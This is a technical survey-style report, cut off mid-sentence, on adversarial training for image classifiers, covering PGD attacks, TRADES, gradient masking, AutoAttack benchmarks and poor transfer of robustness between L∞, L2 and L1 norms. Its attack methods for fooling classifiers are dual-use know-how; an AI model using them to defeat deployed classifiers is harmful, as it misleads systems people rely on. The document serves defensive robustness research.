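# The limits of adversarial training as a defence: perturbation norms, computing cost and distorted decision boundaries

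## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong because someone has deliberately altered it, usually too slightly for a person to notice. The developer attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it the original label for each altered input. For example, a photograph of a cat with engineered noise added goes back into the training data still labelled "cat".

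Most of the research uses neural networks that classify images, and most of it uses the same few public datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and training on it takes far more computation.

### Origins

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign the image to that class. They found one for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different data.

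"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported the first training on adversarial examples. The researchers kept a pool of these examples, refreshed it continually and mixed it into the MNIST training set. Test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a similar network trained without the pool. The main aim at this stage was to improve general accuracy, and security was secondary. Generating the examples was slow because it meant running a numerical optimiser for each image.

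Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search for adversarial images with a single calculation. A network's loss measures how wrong its prediction is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes the prediction worse. Their fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. This took little enough computation to repeat for every batch of training images. They trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked MNIST digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

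Those test attacks were single-step, like the training attacks. Networks trained this way remained vulnerable to attacks that take several smaller steps, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained large networks against a multi-step attack. The survey traces the underlying formula to two papers from 2015, but most people now use "adversarial training" to mean the 2017 method.

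### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the network weights, written θ, that make the average loss small over images x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause near that image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the image. The bars around it stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε is the radius, the largest size allowed. The inputs within that radius of x make up its perturbation ball. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, and the minimum outside represents the training, which adjusts the weights so that even the best attack does little damage.

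Two choices in the formula matter for the rest of this report. The first is the norm and radius of the ball, because training does not penalise errors on inputs outside it. The second is to keep the label y the same across the whole ball, which is safe only if no permitted change alters the correct label.

Nobody can find the exact maximum of the loss for a large network. Mądry and colleagues argued that an approximation is good enough. For several test images, they started their attack from 100,000 random points in the perturbation ball, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. It is not a proof, and they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

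### One training step

The attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the single-step calculation several times and returns to the perturbation ball whenever a step leads outside it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. A training step begins with a batch of images and their labels. For each image, the program picks a random starting point in the ball and then takes K steps of PGD.

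Suppose one colour value in an image is 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the radius is 8, so the attack may change it to anything from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 103. If a higher value increases the loss, steps of size 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The other values in the image move at the same time, each in whichever direction increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used this radius and step size, with K = 7 steps.

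The program then computes the loss on the attacked image with the original label, changes the weights to reduce that loss, and discards the attacked image. The next time the same photograph comes up, the attack starts again from a new random point, against a network whose weights have since changed. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which is why adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training.

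Adversarial training updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, even though the attack itself depends on the weights. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes from Mądry's course, justifies this with Danskin's theorem. When a function is the maximum of many others, its slope at any point equals the slope of whichever one attains the maximum there. It is therefore enough to find the worst input and take an ordinary training step on it. The theorem does not strictly apply, because neural networks violate its assumptions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the loss on attacked images still falls steadily.

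The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### Three norms and their balls

Most research measures the change to an input with one of three norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker can change every value slightly under an L∞ limit, or change a few values drastically under an L1 limit.

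A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, the standard radii are 8/255 (about 0.031) for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, as in Croce and Hein (2021), *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*. Four simple changes to an image show how these limits differ.

| Change to the image | L∞ size (limit 0.031) | L2 size (limit 0.5) | L1 size (limit 12) | Permitted under |
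|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | L∞ only |
| All 3,072 values by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 27.6 | L∞ and L2 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L2 and L1 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | L1 only |

None of the three balls contains another. The top row is a corner of the L∞ ball, where every value has changed by the maximum allowed. Its L2 norm is more than three times the L2 limit, and its L1 norm is eight times the L1 limit. But the L2 limit allows a single value to change by 0.5, which is about 16 times the L∞ limit.

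Two-dimensional drawings of these balls are misleading. A square and a circle with the same centre and equal area share about nine-tenths of that area. But Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, proved that the shared portion of an L∞ ball and an L2 ball of equal volume approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies far from its centre, towards the corners. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, a random point in the L∞ ball has a Euclidean length of about 1.0, twice the L2 limit. Attackers do not pick points at random, so the theorem alone is not enough to determine how well protection in one norm carries over to another.

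### TRADES, a variant that uses the label less

The main alternative to the min-max objective is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the unaltered image wrong already. Or it may get the image right while a decision boundary, the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one class to another, runs within the attacker's reach. TRADES has a separate term for each failure:

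$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for the image x, and x′ is any point in the perturbation ball B around x. The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), is the ordinary loss. The robustness term penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images. Only the accuracy term uses the label, so developers can also compute the robustness term on unlabelled images.

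At the clean image, the two predictions are identical and the gradient of the robustness term is zero, so an attack that started there would never move. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before starting the attack.

The number 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

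A robustness term that doesn't use the label still relies on the assumption that the correct class is the same throughout the ball. It penalises every change of prediction there, including changes that would be correct because the object has become something else. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the term also pushes it to make the same mistake on nearby images. Bai and colleagues list this as a known problem, and later variants try to correct it.

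### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack, norm and radius, and the figure is hard to interpret unless all three are stated. Union accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every one of several perturbation types, so it cannot exceed the lowest of the separate robust accuracies. One L∞-trained network in Croce and Hein's experiments had a robust accuracy of 48.1% for L∞ but only 7.7% for L1, and its union accuracy was 7.7%.

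Robust accuracy depends on the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. If the model classifies an image correctly and the margin is larger than the radius, no permitted attack can succeed. But researchers rarely know the margin exactly, so they run an attack. If it fails, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the attack was too weak to find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which is intractable to compute in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*.

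The best-known way to get a misleadingly high robustness score is gradient masking, where a model appears robust because its gradients give an attack no useful direction. PGD then fails, even though the model can be as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein (2020) give a simple example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying a network's final scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it moves the network's stated confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradients had vanished almost everywhere, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

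Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests a model's robustness with a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and with a version that needs slightly more computation, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

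RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its organisers, Croce and colleagues, fix the norm and radius for each dataset: 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. They exclude some kinds of model, such as randomised classifiers, that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust. These fixed rules make scores comparable, but a high rank is evidence about only one norm at one radius. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to such small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

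### Three charges against the standard defence

Critics make three main objections to adversarial training. First, a network trained against one kind of change may have little resistance to another. Second, running an attack inside every training step makes training take several times as much computation, a burden that is greatest for large models. Third, the method gives every input in a perturbation ball the same label, even if that label is wrong for some of them, and so moves decision boundaries to the wrong places.

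None of these limits is new. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as replacing a human labeler with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Mądry and colleagues saw moving the decision boundary as the purpose of the method. In their illustration, a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through the squares (L∞ balls in two dimensions) around them, and robust training bends the line around the squares. Whether the bent line is better depends on whether each square belongs to a single class. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists poor scaling, poor transfer between types of attack and a persistent loss of accuracy on clean inputs among the method's limitations.

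Adversarial training is still the standard defence, mainly because attacks kept breaking the alternatives. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, while Mądry's network kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A later team broke all thirteen of the newer defences it evaluated, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*.

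Adversarial training has also improved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model against L∞ perturbations had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The 2017 network had 45.8% robust accuracy at the same radius, against a weaker attack.

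## Training against one norm and testing against another

A simple way to test whether adversarial training gives only narrow protection is to train a network against one norm, attack it under another and compare the scores. By 2019 several groups had reported that Mądry's MNIST network, which withstood L∞ attacks, was no more robust than an undefended network under L1 or L2. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), the founding study of the problem, proves that on one simple task no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks, and then measures how far real networks show the same conflict.

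### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

The conflict is easiest to see in a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks one of two classes from the sign of the total. If the label y is +1 or −1, the score y(w·x + b) is positive whenever the classifier is right. An attacker who may add any change δ of size up to ε, measured in the Lp norm, can lower the score to

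$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

The Lq norm of the weights, on the right-hand side, is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. Under an L∞ limit, the best attack moves every input value by ε in the harmful direction, so the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an L1 limit, the best attack changes only the input value with the largest absolute weight, and the damage is ε times that absolute weight. The L2 norm is its own dual.

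Consider two classifiers for inputs with 100 values. Their weights have the same Euclidean length, 1.

| Weights | Score lost under L∞ | Score lost under L2 | Score lost under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| All 100 weights 0.1 | 10ε | ε | 0.1ε |

Training against L∞ attacks favours a few large weights, while training against L1 attacks favours many small ones. Tramèr and Boneh credit this trade-off to earlier work on linear classifiers by Demontis and colleagues.

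The classifier fails only if the damage exceeds its score before the attack. If a single input value identified the class reliably and by a wide margin, a classifier that used only that value could withstand both attacks. Whether the norms conflict therefore depends on which input values carry information about the class.

### A task on which no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh borrowed a set of artificial data from Tsipras and colleagues, who had used it to prove a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

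$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with its average shifted very slightly towards the label, but together the weak features are informative.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, α is 2 and p₀ is 0.95. Then η is 0.02, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time, while the sign of the sum of all 10,000 matches it 97.7% of the time. We can compare a classifier that uses only the strong feature with one that uses only the sum of the weak features. The attacker may use either an L∞ radius of 2η (0.04) or an L1 radius of 2.

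| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | L∞, radius 0.04 | L1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

A change of 0.04 cannot turn a strong feature of +1 into −1, but the same change to all 10,000 weak features can move their sum by 400, twice its average of 200. An L1 budget of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature, but it can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

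Theorem 1 in Tramèr and Boneh's paper shows that, at these radii, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 across the two attacks, even if it combines the two kinds of evidence. A classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 also has an average error of 1/2.

The proof needs only one fixed change from each attacker. Take an input labelled +1 and shift every weak feature by −2η, as the L∞ attacker may. Its strong feature still looks like that of a +1 input, and its weak features now look like those of a −1 input. Next take an input labelled −1 and flip its strong feature, as the L1 attacker may. The result has the same mixture, with a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. The altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution, yet their correct labels are opposite, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Writing r∞ and r₁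 for the two changes,

$$\Pr[f(x+r_\infty)=y]+\Pr[f(x+r_1)=y]=1$$

for every classifier f. Since real attackers can choose their changes freely, they can only push the total lower.

Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2, which is its own dual.

The result depends on the radii. If the L1 radius were below 1, the attacker could not change the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier that uses only that feature would score 95% under both attacks. The theorem establishes that a conflict can exist when each attacker's radius is large enough to erase one kind of evidence. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They hypothesize that real networks rely on superficial statistical patterns that share some properties with the weak features.

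They also applied the argument to rotations and translations, which no norm describes well because shifting a photograph by one pixel looks harmless but can change almost every value in it. In the artificial task, they arranged the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels each way gives 49 positions. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them has no effect. A classifier can resist movement by ignoring every position the strong feature might reach, but it then depends on weak features that an L∞ attacker can reverse. If it uses the strong feature instead, an attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones by moving it. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so resisting one attack nearly rules out resisting the other.

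### Single-norm networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh used the same network designs as Mądry and colleagues and trained a separate network against each type of perturbation. On MNIST, the radii were 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. On CIFAR-10, they were 4/255 for L∞ (half the usual value) and 2000/255 for L1 (about 7.8).

They first needed a new L1 attack for training, because the L1 version of PGD changes only the value with the largest gradient at each step, which is far too slow. Their replacement changes many values per step, choosing those whose gradients are above a set percentile. For testing, they ran several attacks per norm, including some that use no gradients, and counted an image as robust only if all of them failed.

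| Training | MNIST, L∞ | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, L1 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Against L2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Against L1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 53.4% | 66.2% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so random sampling alone could shift it by two or three percentage points. That is far too little to explain the fall from 71.0% to 16.4%, but the small differences between the ordinary and L∞-trained MNIST networks under L1 and L2 are not evidence that L∞ training helped or harmed.

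Transfer between norms was uneven. On CIFAR-10, the L1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks, while the L∞-trained network kept 16.4% under L1 attacks. On MNIST, L1 training gave no protection against L∞ attacks. The radii may explain part of this. An L∞ attack on MNIST can change all 784 values by 0.3, a total change of 235, more than 23 times the L1 limit. On CIFAR-10, the largest total change under an L∞ attack is about six times the L1 limit.

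The L1-trained CIFAR-10 network averaged about 60% accuracy across the two attacks. On real photographs, therefore, robustness to L∞ perturbations conflicts with robustness to L1 perturbations, but a network can have some of both. Networks trained on several perturbation types at once do even better.

The results were starker for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. Against these, the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 8.9% accuracy, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. Training on rotations and shifts raised that accuracy to 82.5% but left L∞ accuracy at 0.0%. On MNIST, the L∞-trained network had 0.2% accuracy against rotations and shifts, while the network trained on them had 94.6% against them and 0.0% under L∞. A defender who knows only that a network is "adversarially trained" can therefore conclude almost nothing about how well it will classify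 a slightly tilted image.

### How the MNIST network hid its weakness

The L∞-trained MNIST network would have seemed much more robust if Tramèr and Boneh had used only gradient-based attacks. Under L2, PGD left it with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the L2-trained network, but an attack that uses only the predicted class reduced the L∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%. Under L1, its accuracy was 66.9% against the gradient attack and 15.0% against an attack without gradients.

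This is gradient masking, and Tramèr and Boneh traced it to the network's first layer. Nearly all the filters there had tiny weights. Three had a single large weight each, which turned them into threshold filters of the form

$$z=\max\big(0,\;\alpha\,(x-0.3)\big)$$

or the same with 0.7 in place of 0.3. Here x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and α is a positive constant. The 0.3 filter gives zero for any pixel darker than 0.3 and responds only above that level.

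Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white. An L∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 can brighten a black pixel to 0.3 at most and darken a white pixel to 0.7 at most. A value of 0.3 is just too low to activate the filter, so the filters remove most of the attack before it reaches the rest of the network. This is an effective defence against the attack used in training because the digits are black and white and the radius is fixed.

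An L1 or L2 attacker can activate the filters by raising a few black pixels well above 0.3. PGD does not find these changes because the filter's output is flat between 0 and 0.3, so the gradient there is zero and does not show which pixels to brighten. Attacks that try changes and check only the resulting class do not need a gradient.

Other researchers had suggested that adversarial training makes all gradients very small. Tramèr and Boneh objected that this would not explain why gradient attacks appear to work properly under L∞. The threshold filters explain both observations because an L∞ attack never crosses the step, so the part of the loss it explores is smooth.

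Some authors had described the network as overfitted to L∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh thought this "somewhat unfair", because the network did exactly what its training objective specified. The failure under L1 and L2 comes from the norm that the developers chose. The misleading PGD scores are a separate measurement problem, and there was no sign of it on CIFAR-10, where gradient attacks cut the L∞-trained network's L1 accuracy to below 20% and the weaker gradient-free attack left it at 52.7%.

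### Newer networks have the same gap

Robust accuracy under L∞ has risen considerably since 2019, but the gains may not fully carry over to other norms. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with L∞ robust accuracies from 43.2% to 71.1%. On average, accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under each network's worst perturbation type than under L∞, and 12.3 points lower when averaged over all types. The networks were consistently least robust to L1 perturbations.

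The direction of this result is credible, but its size is hard to interpret. Talluri lists four L1 radii (1, 3, 5 and 10) and five each for L2 and L∞, but doesn't state which ones produced the 23.5-point figure. The abstract also describes 23.5 as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the body gives that gap as 11.2.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found much larger drops using fixed and stated radii. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images per network at the standard CIFAR-10 radii (12 for L1). Of the twelve L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in their collection, one scored zero under all three norms. The other eleven scored between 51.0% and 67.8% under L∞ and between 4.7% and 16.5% under L1, an average fall of about 50 points, twice Talluri's figure.

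The smaller L1 radii are a likelier cause of the difference than Talluri's use of only one L1 attack. That attack may have been too weak, but this is probably not the main reason, because the same attack did nearly as well on its own as three L1 attacks combined in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 test.

Higher L∞ accuracy did not come with higher L1 accuracy. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks tied for the best L∞ accuracy, 67.8%, and had L1 accuracies of 10.3% and 11.3%. The network with the highest L1 accuracy, 16.5%, had an L∞ accuracy of only 51.1%.

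ImageNet networks vary more. All ten in the same study were trained against L∞ perturbations. At an L1 radius of 40, five kept between 34.5% and 40.9% accuracy, and the other five kept less than 9%. One network from each group had almost the same L∞ accuracy, 46.0% and 45.2%, but their L1 accuracies were 36.0% and 8.6%.

Network architecture may be part of the reason. Croce and Hein tested two L∞-trained ImageNet networks from a single research team, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a design that compares all regions of an image with one another). Their accuracies under L∞ attacks were close, at 36.7% and 35.6%, but under L2 attacks with a radius of 2, the convolutional network scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%. The training norm therefore does not fully determine how well a network resists attacks under other norms, although neither network withstood L1 attacks at the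 large radius tested.

### Whether radii in different norms can be compared

All of these drops depend on the radius chosen for each norm, and there is no obvious right choice. An L∞ radius of 8/255 and an L1 radius of 12 are measured on different scales, and a researcher can make the drop between them look larger or smaller by changing either one.

Croce and Hein calculated the L1 radii at which one ball contains the other for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255. An L1 ball with a radius up to 0.031 lies entirely inside the L∞ ball, so a network's true L1 accuracy cannot be lower than its L∞ accuracy. An L1 ball with a radius of 96.38 or more contains the whole L∞ ball, so the L1 accuracy cannot be higher. The usual L1 radius of 12 lies between these limits and is enough to change four of the 1,024 pixels completely.

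Researchers do not agree on a standard L1 radius for ImageNet. Croce and Hein used 255, enough to change 85 pixels completely, and Scionis and colleagues used 40, enough for about 13. A vision transformer from Debenedetti scored 2.7% at radius 255, and a network from the same source scored 36.0% at radius 40. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude either that L∞ training fails completely under L1 or that most of its protection carries over.

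One way to test transfer without comparing radii across norms is to fix the attack's norm and radius and compare a network trained against that attack with one trained against a different attack. Croce and Hein trained the same small network from scratch against each norm on CIFAR-10, at the standard radii.

| Training | Unaltered images | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
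| Against L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% |
| Against L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% |

Comparing networks under the same attack, down a column, avoids the problem of scale. Under L1 attacks, the L∞-trained network scored 6.3%, while the L1-trained network scored 59.5%. This architecture can therefore learn some robustness at an L1 radius of 12, so the low score reflects the training. Under L2 attacks, the L∞-trained network scored within nine points of the L2-trained network, and the L1-trained network scored within four. Training against either L∞ or L1 protects reasonably well against L2, but protection transfers poorly between L∞ and L1, as the dual-norm argument would suggest.

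Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results pass the same check, at smaller radii. Their L∞-trained network scored 16.4% under L1 attacks, compared with 66.2% for the L1-trained network. Under L∞ attacks, the L∞-trained network scored 71.0%. Each network therefore had a similar score on the type of attack used in its training, so the chosen radii were about equally hard for a network trained on those attacks.

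Scionis and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the radius for each network and norm and measure the area under the curve, so they don't have to choose a radius. They then divide this area by the area for a hypothetical ideal network that matches the best result in the collection on every image. An L∞-trained network from Gowal and colleagues came first of 20 on CIFAR-10 under L∞, with 87.7% of the ideal area, but fourteenth under L1, with 25.5%. An L1-trained network came first under L1, with 81.9%, and sixteenth under L∞, with 43.3%.

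The area measure is also biased, because it gives small and very large radii the same weight. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide whether a network is strong against small changes or large ones, and they recommend looking at the whole curve. The ranking of the networks often depends on the radius. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places as the radius varied.

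## Training against several norms at once

If a network mostly resists the kind of attack used in its training, the obvious remedy is to train it against every norm that matters. Researchers have made this possible with a practical amount of computation, and it raises union accuracy from under 10% to around 50% for the best CIFAR-10 networks. But a jointly trained network is still less robust under each norm than a network trained for that norm alone, and attackers can also use perturbations that aren't bounded by any of these norms.

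### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies. Both run a separate attack on each training image for every perturbation type. The "max" strategy then trains only on the attacked image with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. If there are n perturbation types, and Sᵢ is the set of changes that type i permits, the two objectives are

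$$\text{max:}\;\; \min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{avg:}\;\; \min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The max objective corresponds to union accuracy, which counts an input as a failure if any attack succeeds. The avg objective corresponds to the mean of the separate robust accuracies.

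Under both strategies, computation grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types. A ten-step attack takes ten forward and backward passes through the network, and the weight update takes one more, so training on one norm needs 11 passes per batch and training on three needs at least 31. When Croce and Hein later timed both strategies on CIFAR-10 with three norms, one epoch (a full pass through the training images) took 466 seconds with max and 479 with avg, compared with 151 for L∞ alone. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that a single search over all the permitted changes would be hard to design, because the L∞ and L1 balls barely overlap.

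On CIFAR-10, with radii of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1, the max strategy reached a union accuracy of 61.1% and avg reached 59.4%, compared with 53.1% for the best single-norm network. Tramèr and Boneh also compared these figures with the scores of specialist networks, each trained and tested against attacks in one norm. The weaker specialist scored 66.2%. Without any conflict between the norms, a jointly trained network could therefore have reached 66.2% on the union, provided that both attacks fooled it on the same images. By this measure, the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points. Joint training on L∞ noise and rotations led to a similar loss, reaching 65.7% out of a possible 71.0%.

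The result on MNIST was much worse. Training on L∞, L2 and L1 together gave a union accuracy of 52.4%, while the weakest of the three specialists scored 71.8%. Part of this gap came from gradient masking, because the network learned the same kind of threshold filters as the L∞-trained network. The filters made the L1 and L2 training attacks fail, which kept the training loss low, but gradient-free attacks then broke the network. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks, which would take far more computation.

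The CIFAR-10 shortfall has a different explanation, because Tramèr and Boneh found no such masking there. Their jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they had enough capacity to fit the task but did not generalise well to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not find features that resist both attacks. If so, more training data might help. The failures also overlapped, with most images robust to both attacks or to neither. The max network withstood L∞ attacks on 65.7% of images and L1 attacks on 62.5%. If the failures had been independent, it would have withstood both on only 41%.

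### One attack that chooses a norm at each step

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one, which they called multi steepest descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current attacked image.
2. Make three candidate moves from that image. The L∞ move changes every value by the same amount, the L2 move follows the gradient itself, and the L1 move changes only the values with the largest gradients.
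3. Project each candidate back into the ball for its own norm.
4. Compute the loss for all three, keep the one with the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The attack can start with L∞ steps and switch to L1 later, whereas the max strategy uses one norm throughout each of its attacks. The combined attack also takes less computation, because its three candidate steps share one gradient. Croce and Hein measured its training time at 306 seconds per epoch, about twice the time for a single norm.

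Maini and colleagues reported large gains over both earlier strategies. Croce and Hein then used all three methods to train the same type of CIFAR-10 network from scratch, at almost identical radii, and got a different ranking.

| Training method | MNIST union accuracy, Maini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 union accuracy, Maini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 union accuracy, Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
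| avg | 34.9% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| max | 42.1% | 34.9% | 44.0% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 47.0% | 43.9% |

The 12-point advantage over the max strategy on CIFAR-10 disappeared, most likely because of the quality of the L1 attack used in training. Even the network that Maini and colleagues trained only on L1 attacks kept 7.9% accuracy under L1, while Croce and Hein's equivalent network kept 59.5%. If the L1 attack is weak, the max strategy will rarely select it, so the network trains on few L1 perturbations.

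The advantage of multi steepest descent is better supported on MNIST, where it is easier to tune than the max method. In a search over training settings, about 40% of its runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while 10% of runs with the max method exceeded 40%. The networks it trained also had fewer threshold filters, so they withstood gradient-free attacks better.

### Fine-tuning a network that already resists one norm

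Croce and Hein reduced the computation needed in two ways. They attacked each batch in only one norm, and they fine-tuned a network already trained against a single norm, which means they continued its training for a short time.

They also dropped the L2 attack altogether, for a geometric reason. The decision boundary of a linear classifier is flat. If the L∞ ball and the L1 ball both lie on the correct side of it, so does every point on a line between them. The set of all such points, the convex hull, contains a larger L2 ball than the two original balls do. For CIFAR-10 at the standard radii, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union has a radius of only 0.22, but the largest one inside the convex hull has a radius of approximately

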